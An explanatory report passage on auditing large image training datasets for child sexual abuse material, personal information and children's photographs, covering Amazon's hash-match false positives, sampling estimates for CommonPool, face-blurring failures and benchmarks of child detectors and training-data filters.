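LAION-5B contained at least about a thousand links to abuse images, and nobody has established a maximum. A better count would require perceptual hashes of all the pictures, which Thiel suggested an organisation with a complete copy and enough computing power could produce. Hashing takes the least extra work while a dataset is being built, because the curators' machines are already downloading every picture. Thiel said LAION could have removed all known CSAM at that stage if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. Even perceptual hashes would probably miss some of it, but LAION now similarly recommends that anyone assembling a dataset from the web get hash lists from such organisations, since automatic filters alone are not reliable enough.

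### The NudeNet dataset

Smaller datasets can contain a far higher proportion of abuse material. Researchers use NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, to train software that detects nudity. It had been available for download since June 2019. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used image matching and manual review to find nearly 680 images in the dataset that it knew or suspected to be sexual abuse or exploitation material, or other harmful pictures of minors. More than 120 of them showed victims who had been identified or were already known to the centre.

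That is roughly one image in a thousand. LAION's 2,236 matches amount to one entry in 2.6 million, so the rate in NudeNet was about 2,500 times as high. The categories differ a little, since the Canadian count includes harmful pictures that may not meet a legal definition of CSAM, but this could not explain such a large gap. A more likely explanation is that whoever compiled NudeNet gathered sexual images on purpose and had no dependable way to tell how old the people in them were.

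The reviewers could open the pictures, so they left fewer cases unresolved than Stanford did. But they did not search for previously unknown abuse images, so 680, like Thiel's count, is a minimum.

According to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, more than 250 academic works had cited the NudeNet dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Researchers who only cited the dataset may never have downloaded it, and those who only ran the classifier didn't need the images. The centre looked at 50 of the works and found that 13 had used the images themselves and 29 had used the classifier. The 13 are more serious because those research groups probably stored abuse images on university computers without knowing it. The website that distributed the dataset removed the identified images after the centre sent it a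 notice.

### Amazon's 1.1 million reports

Amazon ran the largest known scan of this kind, though not on an open dataset. During 2025 it checked billions of images and videos from the public web before training its AI models on them. It removed 1,098,047 items as possible CSAM and reported them to NCMEC. The public misunderstood these reports twice before Amazon published a reliable count.

The first misunderstanding arose from a box labelled "Generative AI" on the form companies use to report to NCMEC. A company may tick it because an abuse image is AI-generated, because a user asked a chatbot for one, or because a developer found a real one in training data. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*,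 points out that 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, none of which concerned an AI-generated picture. The newspaper ran a correction the next day, but according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* it said only that the total also included attempts to generate such material. A press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models later cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

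In January 2026 Bloomberg established that the reports came from scans of training data. This led to a second set of headlines, including *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) in The Star, which carried the Bloomberg story, and *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* in Engadget. Readers could reasonably conclude that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of abuse images. The articles did quote Amazon as saying that it used an "over-inclusive threshold" and that a high percentage of the reports were false positives, meaning innocent pictures, but Amazon did not give the percentage.

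In April, Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that staff had reviewed the flagged items and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 1,093,671, or 99.6%, were false positives, and the company withdrew those reports. Almost all of the "high volume" in the headlines was therefore mistaken. The confirmed images are still a serious matter, since each is a record of a crime against a child.

### Why so many matches were wrong

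Exact hashes have no threshold to set, so Amazon must have accepted pictures that merely resembled a listed image. It has not published the tool or the tolerance it used, except to say that the tool was not Thorn's. Nor has it said how many items it scanned beyond "billions". If the number was 5 billion, the false positive rate, meaning the share of innocent items that the tool flagged, was

1,093,671 ÷ 5,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00022, or about 0.02%.

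On this assumption the tool was right about 99.98% of innocent pictures, which sounds excellent. But confirmed abuse images made up only about one item in 1.1 million. With so few real ones to find, even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than true hits:

1,093,671 ÷ 4,376 ≈ 250 false alarms for each true hit.

This ratio comes from Amazon's counts and does not depend on the assumed 5 billion. Statisticians call the underlying problem the base-rate effect. With an error rate of 0.02%, the same tool would have produced about 150 false alarms on NudeNet's 700,000 images. Because NudeNet contained 680 real abuse images, more than four in five alerts would have been correct. Amazon would have needed an error rate about 250 times lower for even half of the alerts on its own data to be correct.

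A small change in tolerance can make a difference of that size. Take the simple 64-bit hash again, and suppose that the bits of unrelated pictures agree or disagree like coin tosses. If *N* is the number of pictures, *L* the number of hashes on the list and *t* the tolerance, the expected number of accidental matches is about

*N* × *L* × [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, *t*)] ÷ 2⁶⁴,

where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of 64. With 5 billion pictures and a list as long as NCMEC's, at 12.1 million hashes, the result is:

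| Differing positions allowed | Expected accidental matches |
|---|---|
| 0 | practically none |
| 4 | about 2,200 |
| 6 | about 270,000 |
| 7 | about 2.3 million |

Amazon's total lies between the last two rows, but the calculation doesn't reconstruct what Amazon did, because real tools use longer codes and real photographs resemble one another more than coin tosses do. It shows how one further step of tolerance can turn hundreds of thousands of false alarms into millions. It also shows why a setting that works well for one user's photo album can fail on a web crawl. Every picture is compared with every entry on the list, so more pictures mean more chances of an accidental match.

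A loose matching threshold is sensible if the company only discards the matched images, since losing a million innocent images out of billions makes almost no difference to a developer. Sending the same matches to NCMEC without human review caused the problem. Amazon already had people verify matches in its consumer photo service before reporting them, but it added this step for web data only later.

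NCMEC could not have caught the errors itself. It told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the picture nor its hash, and that it learned of the false positives only in January 2026. None of the 1.1 million reports gave police anything to act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024 and that it lacked the necessary data because of how it sourced the material. Yet by April Amazon had given NCMEC web addresses for confirmed images where available, so at least some of the information could be recovered.

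The committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, had opened an inquiry that month into Amazon and seven other companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* records that by August 2026 Amazon had people confirm matches from the public web before reporting them, and included the file and its source address in its reports. Amazon changed its practice under political pressure, but the inquiry did not give independent researchers any new right to examine the pictures.

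Amazon's 4,376 is also a minimum, because its staff reviewed only what the tool had flagged, and the tool compared pictures only with known material. Other developers have published less. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found and reported potential CSAM in training data. Anthropic said it scanned but had not reported any from that source, and Meta, which also scans, would not say whether it had found any. NCMEC counted more than 12,000 reports in 2025 from companies other than Amazon that said they had found CSAM in training data. Without knowing how many pictures these companies scanned and how many matches a person confirmed, nobody can tell whether their data contained less CSAM than Amazon's or their thresholds were stricter.

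## Audits that draw a random sample

In a random sample, every entry has the same chance of selection, so the share of a given kind of image found in the sample is an estimate of its share in the whole dataset. Amazon's count of abuse images and Han's count of children's photographs do not show those images' share of the data.

Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool with a random sample of 12.8 million entries, one in every thousand, which they downloaded in April 2025. Gadre and colleagues had already drawn this sample and released it as a small version of CommonPool for contest participants with little computing power. Other auditors can start from the same list of entries, although fewer of its links will work each year.

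### From the sample to the whole dataset

Suppose that *k* of the *n* entries in a sample show a certain thing and that the dataset has *N* entries. The best estimate for the whole dataset is

*N* × *k* ÷ *n*.

A different random sample would have produced a slightly different *k*, so auditors also give an interval. For things that appear in only a small share of entries, the usual 95% interval is roughly

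*N* × (*k* ± 1.96 × √*k*) ÷ *n*.

About 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true number if the auditors recognise every case in their sample. The interval accounts only for chance in the sampling. If the software misses half of the cases, the estimate will be half of what it should be, and the interval will be no wider.

Random samples are also likely to miss very rare images. If CommonPool contained 700 copies of a picture, a sample of one entry in a thousand would have an even chance of including none of them. A sample of one entry in a thousand from LAION-5B would probably contain about two of its 2,236 matches with known abuse images. Tom's birthday photograph, if it is in CommonPool, had one chance in a thousand of being in the auditors' sample.

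### The tools and their errors

Even 12.8 million pictures are too many to look at, so Hong and colleagues used software to pick out entries that might contain personal information, then checked many of them by hand.

| Tool | Use in the audit | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR | Reading text inside pictures | Finds about 68% of the words; about 57% of the words it returns are right |
| Microsoft Presidio | Flagging names, identity numbers and other personal details | Many false alarms; misses unusual wording |
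| Cloudflare's website categories | Finding sites meant for children | Mostly led to toys and cartoons |
| Wayback Machine, a web archive | Dating the pictures | Often has no record of an address |
| Checking by hand | Confirming what the software flagged | Too slow for the larger groups of flagged entries |

The figures for PaddleOCR come from a test in which the team transcribed the legible words in 100 random CommonPool pictures and counted how many of them each of four free text-recognition programs found. EasyOCR came second with 47%, and the other two found 18% and 8%. Developers usually design such programs for scanned documents or handwriting, but CommonPool is full of screenshots and product photographs. Even PaddleOCR missed nearly a third of the words, so the later searches for words such as "resume" must have missed some documents.

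Presidio searches for fixed patterns, such as the digits of a credit card number, and for words that look like names. In the 12.8 million entries, it flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million pictures. It also flagged government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions and 2,800 pictures. Many of these were random strings of digits or letters, so the team used Presidio's results only as a list of places to look.

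Manual checks confirmed that the sample contained credit cards, driver's licences, passports, birth certificates and documents showing social security numbers. Some of the pictures were fakes with captions about generating or buying social security numbers. The team does not estimate how many identity documents the whole dataset contains. It altered details in its published examples so that readers could not find the people in them, which also prevents outsiders from checking those examples.

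The audit's text searches were mainly in English, so captions such as the Portuguese ones beside Han's Brazilian photographs would mostly have escaped them.

### Résumés

The team checked its count of résumés, which includes CVs and cover letters, more carefully than its other counts. It searched the text inside pictures for words such as "curriculum vitae", excluded obvious sample résumés, and then narrowed the results in two steps.

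| Stage | Images in the sample | Same rate in all of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
| Search results that downloaded | 3,634 | 3.6 million |
| Legible résumés that were not clearly fake | 805 | 805,000 |
| Résumés matched to a person online | 168 | 168,000 |

The team counted a résumé as a match only if a public profile or news article had the same name and at least three other shared details, such as a job title, a city or a graduation year. Most matches came from LinkedIn. This rule reliably excludes invented people, but it also excludes real people who have no public profile. The search therefore found between 168 and 805 résumés of real people, and missed others because the text recognition failed. About 14,000 other entries had résumé-related words in their captions, too many for the team to check.

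The first version of the paper, posted in June 2025, gave an interval of 142,000 to 194,000 around the estimate of 168,000. The revised version, published in 2026, gives 136,000 to 200,000, although the number of résumés found stayed the same. The formula above produces the first interval, and replacing 1.96 with about 2.5 produces the second. Using the larger multiplier is the standard adjustment for having 95% confidence that four intervals are all right. This is the likely reason for the change, because the paper scales up counts of résumés, unblurred faces, entries from children's websites and mentions of celebrities.

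Accounts of the audit often quote only the bottom of the range, although the best estimate from the matched résumés is 168,000. For example, UW School of Law's *Focus on Faculty*, which records the paper's publication in the proceedings of the ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law, describes "an estimated 136,000 résumé images".

Many of the 168 résumés contain information about other people. Some give contact details for referees, and others name the applicant's father or list the birth dates of the applicant's children. An applicant can choose to publish their own address, which appears on 112 of the résumés, but a young child listed on a parent's résumé could not have agreed to be included. The team often could not tell whether the applicants had put the résumés online, because 134 of the images came from Bing, Pinterest or SlideShare. Twenty of the résumés appeared on more than one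 image-hosting site.

### The test of face blurring

CommonPool's curators tried to protect the people in its pictures by blurring their faces. They ran a free face detector, SCRFD, on every picture and stored the position of each face it found. The download script blurs those areas unless the user turns blurring off.

Researchers had earlier searched for faces more thoroughly for *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021). They ran Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, on ImageNet's standard version of roughly 1.4 million pictures, which took less than a day and cost $1,500, and then paid crowd workers to correct the results. At the same price per picture, running Rekognition on all of CommonPool would have cost about $13 million before any corrections. To save computing, CommonPool's curators also shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels before running SCRFD, and small faces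 are harder to find in shrunken pictures.

Gadre and colleagues tested both detectors on 3,293 random pictures from CommonPool. They counted a picture with faces as a success only if the detector found every clearly visible face in it. The counts in the last two rows are calculated from the percentages in their paper.

| | SCRFD | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 75.87% | 86.09% |
| Recall | 90.53% | 93.75% |
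| Pictures with a missed face, out of 528 with faces | 50 | 33 |
| Pictures wrongly flagged | 152 | 80 |

The curators regarded recall as more important than precision, since blurring a patch of wallpaper harms nobody's privacy. A recall of 90.53% sounds high, but in a dataset of this size it leaves a very large number of faces visible:

12,800,000,000 × 50 ÷ 3,293 ≈ 194 million pictures.

Because the estimate is based on only 50 misses, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 144 to 256 million. The curators did not publish this calculation, but their paper already contained the figures needed for it when they released the dataset.

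Hong and colleagues ran a larger test, using Rekognition to look for faces that SCRFD had missed in 100,000 random pictures. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found at least one face and SCRFD found none. The team looked at all 1,445 and found that 854 showed real people, 357 showed drawings or cartoons, and 234 showed no face at all. Scaled up, this gives

12,800,000,000 × 854 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 109 million pictures.

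The revised 95% interval is 100 to 119 million, where the first version gave 102 to 117 million.

The estimate from the curators' test is higher because it includes pictures in which SCRFD found some faces but missed others. The later audit left these out, although Rekognition found more faces than SCRFD in about 1,500 of them. The audit also could not count faces that both detectors missed. Its figure of 100 to 119 million is therefore a conservative estimate of how many pictures have a face left visible under the default settings.

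Many of these faces would be hard to recognise because most occupy less than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20, but the team also found many sharp, high-quality portraits. The team compared 400 missed faces with 400 that SCRFD had found. The missed faces were on average less than a third as large, and their pictures were darker. Rekognition's age estimates averaged 26 years for the missed faces and 34 for the others. Such estimates are unreliable, but if the difference is real, blurring protects young people less well than older people.

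A caption or text in the picture can still identify a person whose face is small. Of the 854 pictures, 52 had a name in the picture or caption and 155 had a location. Extrapolated to the full dataset, the 52 pictures correspond to about 6.7 million with a visible face and a name.

Blurring leaves the caption unchanged, so it would not make people anonymous even if the detector worked perfectly. In a separate search, the team found 142 entries that gave a person's full name together with their religion, race or sexual orientation. Faces appeared in 139 of them. The curators' data marked faces for blurring in 119, so the default download of those entries hides the face but still includes the name.

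A user can turn off blurring with one setting. Gadre and colleagues found that blurring made little difference to models that recognise images. In one comparison, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 28.7% to 28.2%. But they warned that it could do more harm to models that generate faces, which gives people training those models a reason to turn it off. Anyone who wants to collect faces can also use the stored face positions to cut them out of the pictures.

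### Children in the sample

Hong and colleagues looked for children in three ways. A keyword search of captions found birth certificates, a child's passport and the photograph of the named child unconscious in a hospital bed. A related search found a high school student named in a caption about a queer event. The student had given an interview and supplied the photograph for a news article. The dataset therefore contains such material, but the keyword search was not exhaustive and its results can't be used to estimate how much there is.

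The second approach started from websites. The team found about 12,700 entries from 493 sites in Cloudflare's "Safe for Kids" category. A third of the entries came from an image host for a forum about radio-controlled models, and the pictures were mainly of toys and cartoons. The team then turned to sites certified under COPPA, the American law on the online privacy of children under 13. Industry groups run the certification schemes, and the operators of member sites intend to follow the law. The team checked all 315 entries in the sample from 52 certified sites and found a child's face in 14, an adult's face in 20 and a name in 14.

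The paper's estimate of 280,000 to 350,000 for the whole dataset covers all entries from certified sites, including those that show no person. Scaling up the 14 sampled entries that show a child's face gives only about 14,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 8,000 to 23,000.

The face-blurring test led to a much larger estimate. Among the 854 pictures in which SCRFD had missed every face, the team marked 48 that unambiguously showed a child under 13. The paper does not scale this number up, but anyone can:

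12,800,000,000 × 48 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 6.1 million pictures.

For a count as small as 48, an exact method is better than the simple formula. The exact method gives a range of 35.4 to 63.6 for the count, or roughly 4.5 to 8 million pictures in the dataset.

This is over 400 times the estimate for certified sites, even though it covers only faces that SCRFD missed. Nearly all pictures of children in CommonPool must therefore come from other kinds of website. This is consistent with the pictures Han found in LAION-5B, which came from family blogs, schools and photographers.

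The 6 million figure also leaves out most pictures of children. It excludes every child whose face SCRFD found, because the default settings blur detected faces, but these pictures are still in the dataset and the faces reappear if a user turns blurring off. It also excludes teenagers, children whose age was unclear, and children facing away from the camera. A school photograph in which SCRFD found one face and missed twenty does not count either.

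No one has published an estimate of how many children appear in CommonPool, but the available figures allow a rough guess. In the curators' test, 528 of 3,293 pictures, or 16%, had visible faces, which implies about 2 billion such pictures in the dataset. If 5.6% of those showed children under 13, the same share as among the 854 missed pictures, there would be about 115 million pictures of them. The true share could be lower, because the missed faces may be younger than average, or higher, because it is hard to be sure that a tiny, dark face belongs to a child. For a proper estimate, someone would have to judge ages in a random sample of all the pictures with faces, which the existing sample would make fairly easy.

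### Locations and leftover captions

Cameras and phones write details called Exif tags into each image file, often including the time and sometimes the place. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had a location tag. The download script garbled these tags, so Hong and colleagues extracted them again from 5,000 of the files. They found a precise latitude and longitude in 28.6% of those files, which scales to about 29 million pictures in the whole dataset. About 6% of the pictures with precise coordinates also had a full name in their tags.

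The name in a photo file usually belongs to the camera's owner or the photographer. If Tom's uncle had entered his name in his camera's settings, the file might contain that name and the coordinates of the house where Tom had his party. These details wouldn't be visible in the picture, and blurring Tom's face wouldn't remove them.

Captions also stay in the dataset after their pictures go offline, as Tom's would if his mother deleted the blog. Extrapolated to all of CommonPool, the link failures in April 2025 amount to about 2.7 billion entries. For each of these, the table still contains the caption and the position of any face the detector found.

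Sensitive pictures do not seem to disappear much faster than others. Links whose captions mention invoices, credit cards or social security numbers failed slightly more often than average, while those whose captions mention résumés failed much less often. The missing pictures had an average of 0.59 faces each, compared with 0.56 for the surviving ones.

Dead links also affect the estimates. The 100,000 pictures in the blurring test presumably came from working links, since a face detector needs a picture to work on. Scaling the results up to 12.8 billion therefore treats the missing pictures as similar to the surviving ones. That is appropriate for a company that downloaded CommonPool in 2023, when all the links worked. For someone downloading it in April 2025, the estimate of unblurred pictures would fall from 109 million to about 86 million, and the estimate of those showing a young child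 from 6.1 million to about 4.8 million. The original download probably contained somewhat more résumés than estimated, because the calculation divides the résumés still online by all 12.8 million entries.

### Checks of other datasets in 2026

Two more recent projects examined image datasets without drawing a random sample. *MONET* (2026), which presents a dataset for training image generators, removed 1.29 million pictures that LAION had dropped during its own clean-up. It removed another 1.19 million that at least one of three detectors had flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe, leaving 118.6 million. Finally, it took a small set of unsafe pictures, looked at the 100 most similar pictures in the dataset and found nothing harmful.

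Looking near known examples would probably find more of the remaining harmful pictures per hour than random viewing, but finding none does not show how many remain elsewhere. If the curators had instead viewed 3,000 random pictures and found nothing harmful, they could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in a thousand was harmful. That would still allow for almost 120,000 harmful pictures, so the two checks would work best together.

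*Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) concerns pregnancy ultrasound scans in LAION-400M. These scans can have details such as the patient's name printed on them. The researchers used embeddings to find the scans, then sharpened and rotated them to help a text-recognition program read them. Another program picked out names, places, dates and phone numbers. This method suits a rare kind of picture that a random sample would mostly miss. It can establish how often the scans it finds reveal a patient's details, but it doesn't cover other medical pictures, such as the surgical photographs Lapine found of herself.

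## Tests of child detectors and of models trained without children's images

Counting or removing all the children's pictures in CommonPool would require software that can tell children from adults in billions of images. Three studies in 2025 measured how well such software works on ordinary web pictures. One also trained image generators on filtered data to measure the effect of the filtering.

The studies report each detector's recall, here the share of children's pictures that it finds, and its false positive rate.

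### How software recognises a child

Most child detectors start with the face. One program finds every face in a picture, and another estimates each person's age. If any estimate is below 18, the detector flags the picture. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested age-estimation programs for NIST, the American standards agency, in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*. They distinguish age estimation from face recognition, which compares two photographs to check whether they show the same person. Age estimation needs only one photograph and does not identify anyone.

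This method should work well on Tom's birthday picture if his face is visible, because young children are the easiest to judge. On visa photographs from Mexico, the best program in the NIST test was off by an average of 0.34 years for babies under one and 3.5 years for thirty-year-olds. If the uncle had photographed Tom from behind, the program would have had no face to judge. Some newer estimators therefore also examine the body, which helps when a face is small, hidden or turned away, according to *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026).

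Other detectors use the caption. A simple one searches for words such as "toddler", while a language model can infer from "blowing out the candles on his sixth birthday" that the picture probably shows a child. Neither method works when the caption is only a filename, such as "IMG_2041".

An image-question model takes a picture and a question, such as "Are there any children in the picture?", and answers in words. It can draw on clothing, body size and surroundings as well as faces.

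Auditors can also combine detectors and flag a picture if any detector flags it. Adding a detector this way can raise recall, but it can also raise the false positive rate, and it can never lower either.

### Hidden faces and silent captions

Earlier test collections contained only pictures with visible faces and had no captions, so they could not show how detectors would perform on a web dataset. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier et al., 2025) introduces a more realistic test built from CC3M, Google's index of links to 3.3 million captioned pictures. About 2.27 million were still online in September 2024. The team used a program that detects people, including drawn ones, to select the 42% that showed somebody, then randomly chose 10,000 of those.

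Two researchers then looked at every picture. They labelled a picture as showing a child if someone in it looked more likely than not to be under 18. Drawings, statues and partly visible bodies counted. They could not agree on 63 pictures. They labelled 1,675 of the other 9,937 (16.9%) as showing a child.

The team tried DeepSeek-V3, a language model, on the captions and Amazon's Rekognition on the faces. Rekognition gives an age range for each face, and the team counted a face as a child's if the range began below 18.

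| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, captions | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Rekognition, faces | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Either of the two | 75.3% | 8.2% |

DeepSeek found 11.2% of the children's pictures that Rekognition missed, and Rekognition found 29.4% that DeepSeek missed. Both missed 24.7%, typically because the child's face was hidden or misjudged and the caption did not mention a child.

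Rekognition detected no face in 15.5% of the children's pictures, and raising the age limit cannot catch those. When the team raised the limit as far as was useful, recall reached 84.5%, but the detector also flagged 72.1% of the pictures without children.

Captions often describe something other than the child. One picture of a child on a beach had a caption about a stranded humpback whale. DeepSeek also missed some captions that plainly referred to children, including one about boys and a girl rolling a snowball. It wrongly flagged a caption about a loft "with twins", which presumably meant beds.

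Kireev and colleagues expected captions to be less useful in other datasets because Google had selected and cleaned CC3M's captions. A later test by some of the same researchers did not support this. DeepSeek identified 58.8% of the children's pictures in CC3M from the captions, using a more detailed question, and 67.5% in a sample from LAION. One possible reason is that the LAION sample contained only pictures with a detectable face, so the children in it were more often the main subject.

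### Teenagers and unequal errors

Even a clear photograph may not show whether someone is 17 or 19. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates facial age estimates as least accurate for teenagers and young adults. It cites NIST's 2024 results, in which the average error for teenagers was about 3 to 5 years.

Errors in age estimation also tend to make detectors miss children. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) found that a model overestimated the ages of younger people and underestimated those of older people in every collection of faces tested. The bias changed direction at around 30 to 40. A detector with a limit of 18 would miss a sixteen-year-old if it overestimated their age by two years.

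Programs that estimate age from photographs miss some groups of teenagers much more often than others. Hanaoka and colleagues measured how often such programs estimated 17-year-olds to be over 25, using photographs taken in immigration offices. One program from the Czech Technical University in Prague made this mistake for 46% of girls born in East Africa and 4% of girls born in Eastern Europe. For boys, the figures were 17% and 3%. A later program from the same university reduced the figures for girls to 15% and 2%. Anyone estimated to be over 25 is also estimated to be over 18, so a filter that used either program to remove children from a dataset would miss at least these shares of 17-year-olds in similar photographs.

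According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, average errors and the gaps between groups were falling among the newest age-estimation programs in May 2026. But NIST's photographs are mostly of people facing an official camera, so these gains may not fully carry over to family snapshots.

### More than 20 detectors compared

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 detectors on the labelled CC3M pictures. They also compared them on 2,000 pictures from LAION-Face, a subset of LAION-400M made up of pictures in which software had found a face. Of the 2,000 pictures, 237 showed a child.

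Each table cell lists recall, then the false positive rate. LLaVA is a freely available model that answers questions about images. The Rekognition figure for CC3M is lower than the one above because the team this time used the middle of each age range instead of the lower end.

| Detector | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| "Child" or "children" in the caption | 10.6% / 0.3% | 5.5% / 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3, captions | 58.8% / 5.9% | 67.5% / 7.0% |
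| Rekognition, faces | 61.0% / 2.5% | 86.1% / 7.1% |
| LLaVA, pictures | 87.9% / 10.9% | 80.2% / 3.0% |
| LLaVA, pictures and captions, plus a long word list | 93.9% / 35.0% | 87.3% / 18.1% |

Searching captions for the word "child" finds only one in ten of the children's pictures in CC3M and one in eighteen in LAION-Face. Rekognition did much better on LAION-Face, where every picture had already passed a face detector. Combining Rekognition with DeepSeek gave the best result on LAION-Face, with a recall of 92.4% and a false positive rate of 13.3%.

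The detector reached 93.9% recall on CC3M, but about two in three of the pictures it flagged in the test showed no child. Much of this was due to its list of 556 entries, which it also matched inside longer words. Creţu and colleagues give the example of "brat", which matches "celebration". The list also contains "son", so the published rule would flag every caption with the word "person", which often replaces a name in CC3M. Matching only whole words would be better for most purposes. With a slightly different version of LLaVA, it cut the false positive rate from 32.4% to 15.6% and lowered recall only from 94.0% to 92.1%.

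Caetano and colleagues had earlier reported a recall of 99.0%, also with a version of LLaVA. They measured it on their hand-picked Portuguese-captioned pictures, 701 with identifiable children and 663 without. They had found candidates by searching the captions for words on topics such as childhood, family and school, which probably favoured easy cases. On 100,000 pictures from Open Images, the same detector had a recall of only 71.7% and a false positive rate of 16.2%.

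Some of that fall reflects bad labels. Caetano and colleagues went through the errors and found many adult women labelled "girl", as well as children labelled "man" or "woman". But the detector also mistook teenagers for adults and raised false alarms on images of crowds.

The hand-picked set was also misleading about false positives, this time making the detector look worse. In that set, the detector wrongly flagged 24.4% of the pictures without children, but it flagged only 15.4% of all pictures in the full collection, including those that did show children. This is probably because the team had deliberately picked confusing pictures for the test.

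The wording of the question can also greatly change how many children an image-question model finds. One version of LLaVA found 87.0% of the children when asked a plain question, but 14.7% when the question also included an instruction to ignore drawings and children whose faces were hidden.

### What a 94% detector would miss in LAION

The benchmark figures allow a rough calculation for the 5.5 billion pairs in Re-LAION-5B. In CC3M, 42% of pictures show people and 16.9% of those show a child, so about 7% of all pictures do. At the same rate, Re-LAION-5B would contain

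5,500,000,000 × 0.42 × 0.169 ≈ 390 million pictures of children.

A detector with 94% recall misses 6% of them:

390,000,000 × 0.06 ≈ 23 million.

The calculation assumes that children are as common in Re-LAION-5B as in CC3M, and that the program used to select pictures with people missed no children. It also assumes that the detector works as well on LAION's pictures as it did in the test.

Children may well be rarer in Re-LAION-5B. The rough guess of 115 million pictures of young children in CommonPool is only 0.9% of that dataset, although it leaves out teenagers, drawings and hidden faces. If the share were the same in Re-LAION-5B, the detector would miss about 3 million pictures there. But its recall would probably be lower on Re-LAION-5B. The same method found only 87.3% of the children in LAION-Face, and at that rate it would miss about 50 million of the 390 million. The researchers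 also tested the method only on English captions, and many captions in Re-LAION-5B are in other languages.

The filter removed 27.2% of CC3M, and about three in four of the removed pictures showed no child. At the same rate, it would remove 1.5 billion pictures from Re-LAION-5B, including about 1.1 billion that show no child.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle for a large company than for a university. Creţu and colleagues needed nine days on eight high-end graphics processors to check the 34.3 million pictures in LAION-Face. At that speed, checking 5.5 billion pictures would take one processor about 32 years, but a company with a thousand processors could finish in less than two weeks.

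### Training a model without children

Some child-safety organisations want developers to remove children's pictures for a different reason. An image generator can combine things it learned from separate pictures, so one trained on both pictures of children and adult sexual material may be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. Removing known CSAM by hash matching is therefore not enough. Among other measures, the organisations recommend removing images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. According to Creţu and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the companies that have pledged to follow these recommendations.

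No one had tested whether filtering children's images out of training data stops a model from generating abuse images. The researchers could not legally or ethically generate such images, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. If a model trained on few pictures of children can still produce a child in glasses, the filter has not stopped it from combining the two concepts.

The researchers trained models of the same design as Stable Diffusion on CC3M and on LAION-Face, using all the pictures for some models and only those left after a filter for children's images for others. They kept the other training conditions the same so that any difference would come from the filter. They estimated that the filter had left at least 9,800 pictures of children in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. Human raters then judged whether the generated images showed a child wearing glasses,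 how old the child looked, and whether the image resembled a photograph or an artwork.

The team measured protection by the number of attempts a user would need. If one attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

If a filter lowers the success rate *r* from 50% to 20%, a user who wants a 90% chance of at least one success needs only seven more attempts (11 instead of 4).

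After filtering, producing the stand-in took only a few more attempts. The children in the images also looked at least six years older on average, so the filter had more effect on the models' ability to depict young children. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection for closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service.

The researchers found that filtering did not protect open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download and change, because further training largely undid its effect. They also tested a concept that was completely absent from the training data, as it would be after perfect filtering, and found that further training could add it. A better child detector would therefore not solve the problem for these models.

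It is uncertain how far these results apply to actual abuse images. The stand-in involves clothed people with visible faces, and the researchers acknowledge that abuse images are more complex. A filter might protect better against such images because they are harder to generate. But commercial models train on far more images, so a filter with the same recall would leave far more images of children in their data and be less effective.

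The word list may also have affected the stand-in. It includes "lasses", which appears inside "glasses", so the published rule would remove pictures whose captions mention glasses. If that happened, the filtered models had less chance to learn about glasses as well as about children. Some of the extra difficulty would then come from the loss of glasses pictures, and the filter would be even weaker than it appeared in the experiment.

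A much broader filter can work better. Creţu and colleagues cite the developers of GLIDE, an earlier model, who removed all pictures of people and then could not get the model to produce a person. Few customers would want a general image generator with that limitation. Companies that run closed models can also add other safeguards, but the experiment did not test filtering combined with them.

### Side effects on "woman" and "playground"

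Removing images of children from the training data also removes everything else in those images. Creţu and colleagues prompted models trained on filtered and unfiltered data for images of a woman, a mother and a playground, 50 times each, and had raters judge the results.

The LAION-Face model became worse at playgrounds after filtering, but the CC3M model did not. According to the researchers, this is because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces on a playground mostly belong to children. Most pictures in CC3M show no people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained.

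Mothers looked older in the images from both filtered models. The filtered LAION-Face model's images of mothers and women also looked more like paintings and less like photographs. The filter probably removed many young adults by mistake, and its word list includes "young woman" as a term for a child.

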